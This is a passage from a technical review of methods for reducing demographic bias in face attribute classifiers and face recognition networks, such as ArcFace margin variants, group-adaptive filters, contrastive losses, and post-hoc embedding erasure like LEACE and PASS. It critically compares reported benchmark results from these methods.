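| Gradient reversal | 24.9 / 77.2 | 14.0 / 82.5 | 6.7 / 81.9 |
| FSCL+ | 6.5 / 79.1 | 4.7 / 82.9 | 3.0 / 83.4 |

The "attractive" label records annotators' opinions, so a classifier with a small gap on it has still learned those opinions. FSCL+ removed most of each gap and lost about a point of accuracy or less. But the team deliberately left out attributes that hardly ever occur in one gender, such as heavy make-up, so the figures don't show how well the method works for a group as rare as blond men.

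FSCL needs gender labels in training, but not for every image. When 5% of the images had gender labels and a classifier predicted the rest, the gap on "attractive" was 18.8 points. That is nearly three times the gap with full labels, but smaller than the 21.0-point gap from contrastive training with an adversary and full labels.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on a version of the hair-colour task in which hair colour goes with gender in 90% of images. Group DRO had an accuracy of 48.9% on the worst group and 80.8% averaged over the four groups. Domain-independent training had 84.9% and 91.2%.

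This result is closer to a repeat of Sagawa's than a refutation of it. The benchmark used a weight decay of 0.0001, the setting at which group DRO reached only 41.1% in the original paper. But it used the strong weight decay recommended by the creators of another method, which retrains on the images a first model got wrong, and that method reached 74.7% without any group labels. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well group DRO performs when set up properly.

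Such defaults are common. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) also used a weight decay of 0.0001 on CelebA. It tuned the hyperparameters for ordinary training but used an earlier benchmark's values for the settings specific to group DRO and to an adversarial method.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned every method separately on each of seven datasets, using more than 10,000 hours on A100 processors. Their CelebA task was to classify hair as wavy or not, with gender as the group. The third column gives accuracy for the gender with lower accuracy, not for the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair type, so it could hide poor results for wavy-haired men. The gap is again an average, in percentage points.

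| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, worse-served gender | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.57% | 83.76% | 18.1 |
| Gap penalty | 85.62% | 83.17% | 6.1 |
| Adversarial training | 86.55% | 83.67% | 18.9 |
| Group DRO | 86.12% | 83.50% | 21.3 |
| Separate classifier per gender | 86.35% | 83.46% | 19.4 |
| FSCL | 85.61% | 82.56% | 14.6 |
| Random image changes | 86.72% | 83.89% | 18.3 |

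The gap penalty cut the equalized-odds gap by two-thirds. It also made the classifier slightly less accurate for both genders, so part of the improvement may be levelling down. FSCL narrowed the gap less than in Park's paper and reduced accuracy by about as much. None of the other methods in the table narrowed the gap.

Tan and colleagues conclude that many mitigation methods do not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. They recommend first trying random changes to the training images, such as rotations, which need no group labels. Across the seven datasets, which also include skin lesions and birds, this did at least as well as ordinary training for both groups. On CelebA, though, accuracy rose by only 0.15 points and the equalized-odds gap did not change, so the method is a sensible default for accuracy but does not remedy an 18-point gap.

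### Why adversarial training can lose to simpler methods

Adversarial training came last in Wang's comparison on CelebA, behind even ordinary training. Wang's team attribute this to redundant encoding, meaning that gender is spread over many features, some of which the task needs, so a network cannot delete it in one place. Hair length, make-up and face shape correlate with gender, and some of them also help to locate or interpret the hair. Oversampling and separate output layers keep those features and only stop gender from determining the prediction.

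One experiment used a network trained only on colour pictures, so whether a picture was in colour could not be a cue for anything. A simple classifier using that network's features could still separate colour from greyscale pictures 82% of the time. Networks evidently pick up such information while learning to recognise images, and removing it harms their performance even when the training data is balanced.

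Poor tuning is not a good explanation for Wang's CelebA result, although defenders of adversarial training can argue that its results depend on tuning. The team searched widely over the weight on the adversary's loss and the adversary's training time. They also required the gender classifier's accuracy to fall by at least one point, because otherwise the search would have picked a model effectively the same as one trained without an adversary.

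Tan's benchmark may show what happens without such a requirement. Its tuned adversarial model was as accurate as ordinary training, but its equalized-odds gap was no smaller. The benchmark selected models by their accuracy for each gender, which probably favoured a weak adversary. Tuning can therefore prevent a loss of accuracy, but on this task it left no reduction in the gap. The method did better on another of the benchmark's datasets, where the task was to judge whether a person's face is visible in a photograph. There it raised accuracy from 67.6% to 70.7% and cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 4.3 points to 2.8.

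The other reply is that the harm from adversarial training depends on how strongly group and label are correlated. The arithmetic of the hair-colour example supports this: the more strongly blond hair predicts gender, the more hair information the network must remove to hide gender. Park's figures also fit, since gradient reversal more than halved the gap for bags under the eyes, which had the smallest gap of the three attributes under ordinary training, but barely changed it for attractiveness, which had the largest. However, three attributes are little evidence, and Wang's analysis by degree of imbalance covers only domain-independent training. Settling the question would take an experiment that varies the share of blond men and retunes the adversary each time.

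Adversarial training can narrow the demographic gap in one kind of error while widening it in another. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) reports results for the black hair attribute in CelebA as ratios between the genders, where 1 means parity. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the ratio of false positive rates from 0.584 to 0.686 but lowered the ratio of true positive rates from 0.988 to 0.963.

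## Training face recognition networks with fairness terms

A face recognition network has to compare people who were not in its training data, whereas a hair-colour classifier predicts the same labels in training and in use. Developers therefore build fairness terms into the loss that shapes the recognition network's embeddings, which is usually ArcFace or a closely related loss.

### The ArcFace loss

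During training, the network's last layer holds one list of numbers for each person in the training set. This list acts as the person's centre, the point around which that person's embeddings should gather. The software scales all embeddings and centres to length 1, so only the angles between them matter. For an image of person y, let θ_y be the angle between the embedding and y's centre, and θ_j the angle to the centre of another person j. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, define the loss as:

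loss = −log { exp(s × cos(θ_y + m)) ÷ [exp(s × cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s × cos θ_j)] }

The loss uses a scale s of 64 and a margin m of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. When m is zero, it is an ordinary softmax loss on scaled embeddings.

Suppose an embedding lies 50 degrees from its own centre and 65 degrees from the nearest other one. Without the margin, the loss is less than one millionth, so training leaves the image where it is. With the margin, the loss treats the 50 degrees as 79 and comes to about 14. Training then keeps pulling the image towards its own centre and away from the other, until its own angle is smaller by 29 degrees or more. The result is a tight cluster for each person, with clear gaps between clusters. (CosFace gets a similar effect by subtracting the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle.)

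After training, developers discard the centres and keep only the part of the network that produces embeddings. The gaps between different people's embeddings make the network useful on people outside the training set. According to Deng and colleagues, plain softmax separates the people in the training set but does not spread faces well enough to tell new people apart.

ArcFace applies the same margin to everyone, but this does not produce equal gaps. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 34-layer ArcFace network on the mostly Caucasian CASIA-WebFace and measured average angles on RFW, in degrees:

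| Angle | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an image to the centre of that person's images | 36.2 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| From a person's centre to the nearest other person's | 65.8 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 58.5 |

Photographs of the same person cluster about equally tightly in every group, but photographs of different people lie closer together in the three non-Caucasian groups. This raises the similarity scores between different people and causes extra false matches.

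### Why methods for classifiers carry over badly

Most remedies for attribute classifiers rely on every label occurring in every group, as "blond" does among both men and women. In face recognition, each label is a person, who normally belongs to a single racial group, so a label cannot be compared across groups. Features that vary with race also help tell people apart, and a network that discards them loses accuracy.

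A fairness term based on average scores is also barely affected by the tail of the non-mated scores, where false matches occur and groups differ most. In *Consistent Instance False Positive Improves Fairness in Face Recognition*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a 34-layer ArcFace network on RFW with a single threshold for all groups. The standard deviation across the four groups was 7.6 for the false match rate and 0.97 for the false non-match rate, even though the training data was racially balanced.

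Wang, Zhang and Deng (2022), in *Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition*, compared two methods borrowed from classification with several designed for recognition. All of them used a 34-layer network, the ArcFace loss and the unbalanced BUPT-Globalface training set. These are the accuracies on RFW, in per cent, which under the usual protocol means a separate threshold for each group:

| Method | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Standard deviation |
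|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, same margin for all | 97.37 | 95.68 | 94.55 | 93.87 | 1.53 |
| Learned image weights | 96.35 | 95.32 | 94.25 | 93.48 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial training | 96.63 | 95.27 | 94.17 | 93.70 | 1.30 |
| Margins set by group size | 97.03 | 95.58 | 94.40 | 95.18 | 1.10 |
| RL-RBN | 97.08 | 95.63 | 95.57 | 94.87 | 0.93 |
| Meta Balanced Network | 96.87 | 96.20 | 95.63 | 95.00 | 0.80 |

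Learned weights and adversarial training both reduced the standard deviation, but accuracy fell in all four groups. The last three methods in the table, which vary the margin, raised accuracy for the African group by a point or more.

### A margin for each group

If the network places different people from one group too close together, a larger margin for that group keeps the loss high until they move apart. The margins are hard to choose. Setting them in inverse proportion to group size improved recognition of African faces but not Asian ones. Asians outnumber Indians and Africans in BUPT-Globalface, so they got a smaller margin, although they were the hardest group to recognise even with balanced data.

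RL-RBN, Wang and Deng's method, learns the margins by trial and error. With the ArcFace loss, the margin for Caucasians stays at 0.3 and the other groups can have 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. The method has three stages:

- Train a trial network, repeatedly raising, lowering or keeping one group's margin for one pass through the data. Record how each change affects the differences between that group and Caucasians in the spread of each person's images and the distance between people.
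- From these records, train a small second network to predict which change will reduce the differences most over the long run.
- Train the real recognition network while the second network adjusts the margins.

The Meta Balanced Network calculates the adjustment instead. It uses a small, carefully cleaned set of images with 500 people from each group. At each training step, it makes a trial update to the recognition network with the current margins, then tests the result on the clean set. For each clean image it computes:

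l = exp(d₊² − 0.5 × d₋²)

Here d₊ is the distance to the least similar image of the same person, and d₋ the distance to the most similar image of someone else. A high value means the network handles that face badly. The method then compares each group's average with that of Caucasians:

skewness = Σ_g |mean l in group g − mean l for Caucasians|

Finally, it calculates how a small change in each margin would have altered the skewness after the trial update, adjusts the margins to reduce it, and carries out the real update. Margins can take any value and are not limited to four steps as in RL-RBN.

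Both methods treat Caucasians as the standard and try to shrink the gap between them and other groups, which can happen because results improve for the other groups or worsen for Caucasians. With the Meta Balanced Network, the accuracy gap between Caucasian and African faces fell from 3.50 points to 1.87. About 70% of that came from better results for African faces and 30% from worse results for Caucasian ones. With balanced training data, accuracy instead rose in all four groups, and the standard deviation between them fell from 1.11 to 0.58. On faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera, the method cut the gap between Caucasian and African faces from 6.58 points to 1.97.

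Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is fairer than RL-RBN, but their evidence is mixed. Both papers also trained on smaller sets of 12,000 celebrities with a varying share of Caucasians, using a softmax-based version of each method:

| Caucasian share of training data | Softmax | RL-RBN | Meta Balanced Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.64 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2.98 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
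| 60% | 3.26 | 1.25 | 2.02 |
| 70% | 3.46 | 1.77 | 2.19 |

The figures are standard deviations of accuracy on RFW, and RL-RBN had the smaller one in every comparison. Each group's accuracy is measured on 6,000 pairs and has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.80 in the larger experiment is too small to rank the two methods, though both are clearly better than using a single margin.

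The 2022 paper also presents its work as a study of skin tone, using a four-group test set that is RFW under a new name, with Caucasians labeled tone I, Asians tone II, Indians tone III and Africans tone IV. Its results therefore compare racial groups and cannot separate skin tone from other differences between those groups.

RamFace, by Yang and colleagues, likewise adjusts margins for different ethnic groups. Linghu and colleagues found no public code for it, so they wrote their own version. All of these methods need group labels during training but not when the trained network is used.

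### Filters for each group

A network can also process each group's faces differently. The group adaptive classifier (GAC), from Gong, Liu and Jain (2020), in *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, first uses a separate 18-layer network to predict the person's group. Some layers of the recognition network then adapt their filters, the small grids of weights that pick out patterns in an image:

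filter for group g = shared filter × mask for group g, multiplied number by number

Each adaptive layer also learns how strongly to weight each filter's output for each group. The method compares the groups' masks during training to decide which layers need to adapt, and replaces similar masks with their average. An extra loss term evens out how widely each person's embeddings spread, which affects mated scores but does not directly affect false matches.

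GAC adds little to the size of the network, which grows from 43.6 million to 44.0 million parameters. In the main experiment, with 50 layers, training on BUPT-Balancedface and testing on RFW, the reported accuracies give a fall in standard deviation from 0.96 to 0.58. Gong and colleagues report a larger fall, from 1.11 to 0.58, because they used different versions of the standard deviation formula for the two figures. The accuracies for the 50-layer ArcFace baseline are also identical, in all four groups and to two decimal places, to those that Wang and Deng had published for a 34-layer network. The comparisons at other depths are more trustworthy. The standard deviation fell from 1.36 to 0.81 with 34 layers, and from 0.91 to 0.72 with 100.

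Another limitation is that GAC needs a group label for every face. The main experiment used the true labels, but a deployed system would have to predict them. With predicted labels, the standard deviation rose from 0.58 to 0.79, and with random labels it rose to 1.03. If the system assigned two photographs of the same person to different groups, it would process them with different filters, which could cause a false non-match.

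A second experiment used predicted labels and divided people by both race and gender. In each of five rounds, the networks were trained on four-fifths of the people and tested on the remaining fifth. Accuracy rose in all eight groups, and its standard deviation across the groups fell from 0.69 to 0.56. The error rate fell from 4.29% to 2.91% for East Asian women, the group with the most errors, and from 2.07% to 1.20% for Black women, the group with the fewest. The gap between these two groups narrowed from 2.2 percentage points to 1.7, but the ratio of their error rates grew from 2.1 to 2.4, so whether the system became fairer depends on which measure is used.

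### Separating identity from demographics

*Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation* (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2019) takes the opposite approach and aims to keep demographic information out of the embedding. Its method, DebFace, uses a shared network to turn each image into four lists of 512 numbers, one each for identity, gender, age and race. A separate classifier for each list learns to predict the corresponding label. Adversarial training then makes the gender classifier, for example, fail on the identity list. A fifth classifier is trained to distinguish the four lists of a single face from lists shuffled between faces. The shared network is trained to make this classifier fail, which removes further statistical links between the lists.

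The separation was only partial. A new classifier could still predict gender from the identity list with 73% accuracy, compared with 95% from an ordinary embedding, and race with 62% accuracy, compared with 90%.

The researchers trained a 50-layer version on MS-Celeb-1M, using predicted demographic labels, and tested it on a mix of four datasets. They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, in per cent, which is a poor guide to results at a strict threshold. The standard deviation of this measure fell from 5.49 to 3.70 across racial groups, from 3.13 to 1.83 across age groups and from 0.50 to 0.15 between the sexes. Accuracy rose for groups with few images but fell for groups with many, so part of the narrowing came from these losses.

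Without demographic cues, the network confused people from different groups more often. On IJB-A, a test set of web photographs and video frames, its true match rate at an FMR of 0.001 was 87.6%, compared with 90.2% for the ordinary network. Combining DebFace's gender, race and identity lists in a small additional network restores those cues and raised the rate to 92.2%. The researchers recommend this only where bias is less of a concern.

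The DebFace paper also claims an improvement over RL-RBN on RFW, with a standard deviation in accuracy across groups of 0.83 against 0.93. The 0.93 is a misprint in Wang and Deng's paper. Calculated from the published accuracies in the same way as DebFace's figure, RL-RBN's standard deviation is 0.63. Its average accuracy was also higher than DebFace's.

### Penalising uneven false positives

Xu and colleagues work on false matches directly and need no group labels. Their idea is to treat each training image as a group of one. For every image, the method counts how many other people's centres are similar enough to count as a match at a common threshold T. Dividing by the number of other people gives the image's own false positive rate, γ_i. The method sets T for each batch so that the overall rate, γ, is 0.0001, and then adds a penalty to a margin loss:

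loss = −log { exp(s × (cos θ_y − m)) ÷ [exp(s × (cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s × (cos θ_j + α × γ_i ÷ γ))] }

With 28,000 people in the training set, an average image has 2.8 false positives. An image with 14 has five times the overall rate. If α were 0.01, the loss would add 0.05 to this image's similarity to every other person, and at a scale of 64 each of them would count about 25 times as much. Images of people who are easily confused with others therefore have more influence on training, whatever their race, age or gender. In practice, the method also weights each false positive by the square of its similarity.

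With a 50-layer network trained on BUPT-Balancedface, Xu and colleagues' method reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the four RFW groups from 0.73 with ArcFace to 0.57, and accuracy rose in every group. With 100 layers, the standard deviation fell from 0.98 to 0.82. These figures use a separate threshold for each group, which hides most of the gap in false matches. Xu and colleagues also chose two of the method's settings using results on RFW itself. The standard deviation ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 across the values they tried, so that choice probably explains part of the reported gain.

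The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.75 for a 34-layer network on the unbalanced BUPT-Globalface, the lowest in its comparison. But the accuracies it lists give a standard deviation of about 1.00, slightly worse than RL-RBN's 0.93.

The paper does include a test with one threshold for all groups, which is closer to its purpose. It defines a "bias degree" for D groups:

bias degree = (1 ÷ D) × √[Σ_g ((FMR_g − mean FMR) ÷ overall FMR)²]

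The new method had a lower bias degree than RL-RBN at every threshold tested. At an overall FMR of 0.00001, for example, the bias degree was 1.18 for the new method and 2.49 for RL-RBN on BFW, and 258 and 352 on RFW. The overall FMR must come from a different and much easier set of pairs, because if it were the average of the groups' rates, the bias degree could not exceed 0.94 with eight groups or 0.87 with four. The bias degree would therefore also fall if every group's FMR dropped by the same proportion, leaving the ratios between groups unchanged.

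### Balancing individuals or whole distributions

*MixFairFace* (2022) also needs no group labels. Its premise is that a system is fair only if it works about equally well for every individual. During training, it blends the network's internal features for two people and measures which of them the blend resembles more. If the blend is much closer to one person, the network represents that person more strongly, and an added module, the MixFair Adapter, learns to reduce the difference. Blending features without this correction changed neither accuracy nor fairness, and blending the photographs themselves made recognition worse.

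On BUPT-Balancedface, the method reduced the standard deviation across demographic groups by 43% compared with CosFace and slightly raised the average true positive rate. Balancing individuals should also help unlabelled groups, but it risks focusing training on people who are hard to recognise for other reasons, such as blurred photographs or wrong identity labels.

In 2024, Ketan Kotwal and Sébastien Marcel proposed regularising the distribution of scores during training. Their method adds a term to the training loss that pulls every group's scores towards the same preset distribution and penalises differences between groups. Once trained, the system needs no group labels. In the earlier example, where non-mated scores averaged 0.10 in group A and 0.16 in group B, training with this term would aim to remove that difference.

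But aligning the averages is not enough. Suppose both groups have a mean of 0.10, but the standard deviation is 0.08 in one and 0.09 in the other. At a threshold of 0.38, the second group's FMR is still four times the first's. Kotwal and Marcel also note in their later review that two groups' mated and non-mated scores can overlap to a similar degree and still produce different error rates, because the distributions have different shapes. A distribution term has to match the groups' scores at the extreme end of the curve, where a training batch supplies very few examples.

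### Searching for a fairer architecture

All of these methods start from a standard network, but Samuel Dooley and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of the bias comes from the network's design. They used an automated search over architectures and training settings together to find combinations with high accuracy and a small gap between demographic groups. On CelebA and VGGFace2, the networks they found offered a better trade-off between the two than standard designs and existing mitigation methods.

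The results above support the premise that design matters, but they conflict on which designs are fairer. The standard deviation of ArcFace's accuracy on RFW was smaller with 100 layers than with 34 in Gong's experiments, but larger with 100 than with 50 in Xu's. Linghu and colleagues found that going from 50 layers to 100 reduced the standard deviation from 0.93 to 0.67 but, with one threshold for everyone, raised the Gini coefficient of FNMR from 0.135 to 0.157. A search that minimised the standard deviation would therefore pick the deeper network, while one that minimised the Gini coefficient would pick the shallower one. The choice of measure matters more here than in ordinary training, because the search will favour designs that score well on the measure even if they are worse in ways it leaves out.

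### DeSCon: separating look-alikes within a group

The demographic-based supervised contrastive loss (DeSCon), which Linghu and colleagues introduced in 2026, combines ArcFace with a second term that compares photographs directly. For an anchor image a, the second term is:

L_con(a) = −(1 ÷ |P|) × Σ_{p in P} log { exp(s × cos(a, p)) ÷ Σ_{x in P or N} exp(s × cos(a, x)) }

P contains the other images of the same person in the batch. In the version the team recommends, DeSCon-Hard, N contains the ten images of other people from the same demographic group that are most similar to the anchor. The full loss for a batch of B images is:

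L = (1 ÷ B) × Σ_b w_d × [L_ArcFace(b) + λ × L_con(b)]

The scale s is 64 in both terms, λ is 1, and w_d is the group weight from the section on rebalancing, which equals 1 when the groups are balanced. Each batch has 256 images and includes mated pairs from every group. Training DeSCon took almost the same time as training ArcFace, and DeSCon needs no group labels after training.

The second term acts on the tail of the non-mated scores because ArcFace compares an image with centres, which each summarise many photographs of a person, rather than with other photographs. Two people can have well-separated centres and still have one pair of photographs that look alike, perhaps because both are blurred or taken from the same angle. A deployed system compares photographs, so this pair causes a false match, and DeSCon can push the pair apart.

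The force pushing images of two different people apart is proportional to exp(64 × similarity), so a pair with a similarity of 0.5 gets about 360,000 times the push of a pair with a similarity of 0.3. Choosing the second person from the anchor image's own demographic group ensures that the most similar faces in every group get this stronger push. If one group's faces are more crowded together, that group has a higher loss and its faces are pushed apart harder.

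Batch size limits how far into the tail this reaches. A batch of 256 contains only about 60 strangers from the anchor's group, so the ten hardest are roughly the top sixth, while a false match rate of 0.00001 depends on the top 1 in 100,000. The rarest look-alikes affect training only when they happen to land in the same batch as the anchor.

The team compared DeSCon-Hard with plain ArcFace using one threshold for all groups. In each cell, the first figure is for ArcFace and the second for DeSCon-Hard:

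| Training set and depth | Test set | TMR | Gini of FMR | Gini of FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUPT-Balancedface, 50 layers | RFW | 74.1% → 74.7% | 0.637 → 0.577 | 0.135 → 0.119 |
| | BFW | 76.6% → 77.4% | 0.440 → 0.418 | 0.198 → 0.178 |
| | VGGFace2 | 87.0% → 87.2% | 0.789 → 0.767 | 0.133 → 0.123 |
| BUPT-Balancedface, 100 layers | RFW | 75.4% → 75.8% | 0.879 → 0.637 | 0.157 → 0.133 |
| | BFW | 78.0% → 79.9% | 0.641 → 0.344 | 0.216 → 0.194 |
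| | VGGFace2 | 87.9% → 88.0% | 0.865 → 0.798 | 0.144 → 0.138 |
| BUPT-Globalface, 50 layers | RFW | 78.5% → 78.9% | 0.637 → 0.455 | 0.064 → 0.063 |
| | BFW | 74.9% → 74.9% | 0.820 → 0.662 | 0.135 → 0.128 |

Both Gini coefficients fell in all eight rows, and the true match rate hardly changed. That consistency is the best evidence for the method, though the rows are not independent because they come from only three pairs of networks. Individual rows are weak evidence about false matches. RFW has only about 11 false matches, so the change from 0.637 to 0.577 amounts to one false match falling in a different group.

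The same shortage makes it hard to say whether the gains come from choosing the hardest look-alikes. On RFW with a 50-layer network, a version that used all other people from the anchor's group had a Gini coefficient of false match rate (FMR) of 0.819, worse than plain ArcFace. But with AdaFace, a stronger margin loss, in place of ArcFace, that version did slightly better than DeSCon-Hard (0.577 against 0.637, where the baseline was 0.940).

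In the first row of the table, DeSCon-Hard would have looked like a failure by the field's usual measure, because the standard deviation of accuracy on RFW with separate thresholds rose from 0.93 to 0.99.

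## Adjusting learned face representations after training

All the methods in the last section require training the recognition network itself. Organisations that license their network or have already stored millions of embeddings can instead keep the network frozen and either change its embeddings or refit the small layers that turn its features into a decision.

The most popular approach is to remove group information, such as whether the person is a man or a woman, from the embedding so that the system treats groups alike. This doesn't guarantee equal error rates, and it can also reduce accuracy.

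### Projecting out a direction

Suppose that gender shows up in the embeddings along a direction v of length 1. The simplest remedy subtracts each embedding's component in that direction:

x′ = x − (v · x) v

In a two-dimensional example with v = (0.8, 0.6), a photograph of a woman has the embedding (2, 1). Its component along v is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The projection subtracts 2.2v = (1.76, 1.32), which leaves (0.24, −0.32). This new embedding has a component of zero along v, as does every other projected embedding.

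A different woman's photograph, at (1.2, 0.4), also lands on (0.24, −0.32). The two embeddings differed only along v, so the system can no longer tell the women apart. Real embeddings have hundreds of other dimensions, so the loss is much smaller, but some remains because features that differ on average between men and women also differ among women.

One projection may not be enough, because a new classifier can often find gender along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced for text in 2020, trains a linear gender classifier, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Each round removes one dimension. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a related method, RLACE, which trains a linear predictor to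 recover the attribute and an opposing projection to prevent that recovery.

Least-squares concept erasure, the method of *LEACE* (2023), needs no repetition. For an attribute with two values it removes a single direction:

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ the covariance matrix. The formula centres the embeddings and rescales them to vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the component along which the men's and women's averages differ, and the formula undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original embedding. Men and women then have the same average embedding, so no linear classifier can predict gender with a lower average loss than one that gives every face the same score. Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the embeddings least.

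### Linear and nonlinear removal

A nonlinear classifier can still predict gender from embeddings when both groups have the same average. Suppose women's embeddings lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in equal numbers. Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear classifier fitted in the usual way learns nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can learn to do that.

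Real embeddings behave in much the same way. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to the CelebA embeddings of four general-purpose vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other stood in for a sensitive attribute to erase. They then tried to recover the erased attribute and measured success as the chance that a face with the attribute scores above a face without it, where 0.5 is guessing:

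- A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser, as the mathematics guarantees.
- On new people, a linear classifier scored between 0.54 and 0.55.
- On new people, a small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

An engineer who checks an erased embedding only with a linear classifier could conclude that the information is gone when most of it is still there.

### Why unreadable gender doesn't mean equal errors

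*LEACE* also describes a version for cases where the group label is known for every image. With two groups, it moves all the men's embeddings by one fixed amount and all the women's by another, so that the averages coincide. Any two photographs of women stay exactly as far apart as before. If the system compares embeddings by distance, no same-gender score changes, and neither does either group's false match rate (FMR) or false non-match rate (FNMR). A linear classifier can no longer read gender, and the error gap is what it always was. (With cosine similarity the scores do change, because the angles are measured from a fixed origin, but nothing in the method makes them more equal.)

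Perfect nonlinear removal would achieve more by giving women's embeddings exactly the same distribution as men's. Two random women would then match as often as two random men, so the FMRs would be equal. The FNMRs could still differ, because photographs of the same woman might be more scattered than photographs of the same man. A man and a woman would also match as often as two women, so the system could no longer use gender to tell strangers apart.

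Removing gender information can create an error gap between men and women in attribute classifiers. In the earlier hair-colour example, 25% of women and 2% of men are blond. After LEACE, any linear hair classifier must give men and women the same average score. Suppose dark-haired women average 0 and blond women 1, so women average 0.25 overall. If blond men also score one point above dark-haired men, dark-haired men must average 0.23 and blond men 1.23 to give men the same overall average. If scores are equally spread within each group and everyone has the same cut-off, the classifier wrongly labels a larger share of dark-haired men than dark-haired women as blond, and correctly identifies a larger share of blond men than blond women.

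He and colleagues prove that, in general, when the task and the group are correlated, no useful linear score from an erased embedding can have an average that depends on the task label alone. A similar result holds for perfect nonlinear removal, so a stronger eraser would not avoid the problem. The shift might help if the original classifier missed too many blond men, but its size depends on how common blond hair is in each group, not on the error gap.

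Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes gender differences only among people with the same task label, such as the same hair colour. Where gender and the task label were strongly associated, it avoided about two-thirds of the accuracy loss that LEACE caused for linear classifiers on comparisons between groups. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method has no obvious counterpart in face recognition, where the task label is a person's identity, so everyone with the same label normally has the same gender.

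### Vision-language models

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, places pictures and text in one embedding space, so a user can type "a photo of a doctor" and rank pictures by their similarity to the words. Engineers can project a gender direction out of the picture embeddings, the text embeddings or both. They can find this direction without labelled faces by taking the difference between the embeddings of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". A prompt-based alternative adds a few learned vectors to the start of every query, trained to keep an adversary model from predicting gender from the similarity scores.

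Researchers often test such methods by searching FairFace and looking at who comes up. A common measure, MaxSkew, is the highest value across groups of:

ln(group's share of the top results ÷ group's target share)

If men make up 700 of the top 1,000 results and the target is half, MaxSkew is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5), or 0.34. A score of zero means the results match the target. But FairFace doesn't record who is a doctor, so there are no error rates to compare. A randomly shuffled list would also score close to zero.

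He and colleagues' 2026 CelebA results suggest that projection leaves much of the information about an erased attribute in CLIP's image features. Among faces with the same task label, an attacker could still recover the attribute after LEACE with a score of 0.900, keeping 96.3% of the original advantage over guessing. The features came from just before CLIP's shared space for images and text, so these figures don't directly describe search results.

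### Adversarial removal: SensitiveNets and PASS

Adversarial training can target nonlinear information too, and engineers can apply it to embeddings from a frozen network. *SensitiveNets* (2019) reports cutting the performance of gender and ethnicity detectors by 60–80% while reducing face verification performance by only 5%. As *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023) describes it, the method adds this penalty to the training loss:

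penalty = log(1 + |0.9 − P(male)|)

P(male) is a gender detector's output for the new embedding. The penalty is zero when the detector scores every face 0.9, male or female, and about 0.59 for a face scored 0.1. It is useful for gender to be hard to detect from the embedding and for overall accuracy to be good, but neither result measures the error gap.

Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, did measure the gap. PASS, short for Protected Attribute Suppression System, uses one small layer to compress a frozen network's 512 numbers to 256. An identity classifier and several gender classifiers all read the result. The layer's loss is:

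loss = identity loss + λ × max over gender classifiers k of L_k

L_k is lowest when gender classifier k gives both genders a probability of 50%, so the layer always trains against the classifier whose outputs are furthest from 50%. Training updates only one gender classifier at a time. If it updated them all together, the layer could move gender information to a new part of the embedding, then move it back once every classifier had learned the new location. Updating one classifier at a time reduced a new classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from ArcFace embeddings from 82.1% to 73.7%, while updating them all together reduced it only to 81.8%.

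The table shows how the gap in true match rate (TMR) between men and women changed on IJB-C, a set of web photographs and video frames. Gaps are in percentage points. MultiPASS also removes information about race.

| Embeddings | Accuracy of gender classifier | Gap at FMR 0.00001 | Gap at FMR 0.0001 | Gap at FMR 0.001 | Overall TMR at FMR 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 82.1% | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 95.3% |
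| PASS | 73.7% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 94.6% |
| MultiPASS | 68.4% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 93.4% |

Gender became steadily harder to predict from the face representations, but the gap rose, fell or stayed the same depending on the threshold. The only large reduction, from 2.1 points to 0.3, coincided with a drop in the overall true match rate (TMR) from 92.9% to 88.1%.

PASS closed more of the gender gap with Crystalface, a weaker network than ArcFace. At an FMR of 0.0001, it removed more than 90% of the gap, although overall TMR fell from 91.0% to 83.9%. Yet gender readability fell from 86.7% to 80.5%, a smaller drop than with ArcFace. The amount of gender information a method removes is evidently a poor guide to how much of the gap it closes.

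Dhar and colleagues support the opposite view by comparing the two original networks. Gender was harder to read from ArcFace than from Crystalface, and ArcFace also had smaller gaps at most thresholds. But ArcFace is the more accurate network, which could explain its smaller gaps, and two networks are too few to establish a trend.

### Moving embeddings with a small module

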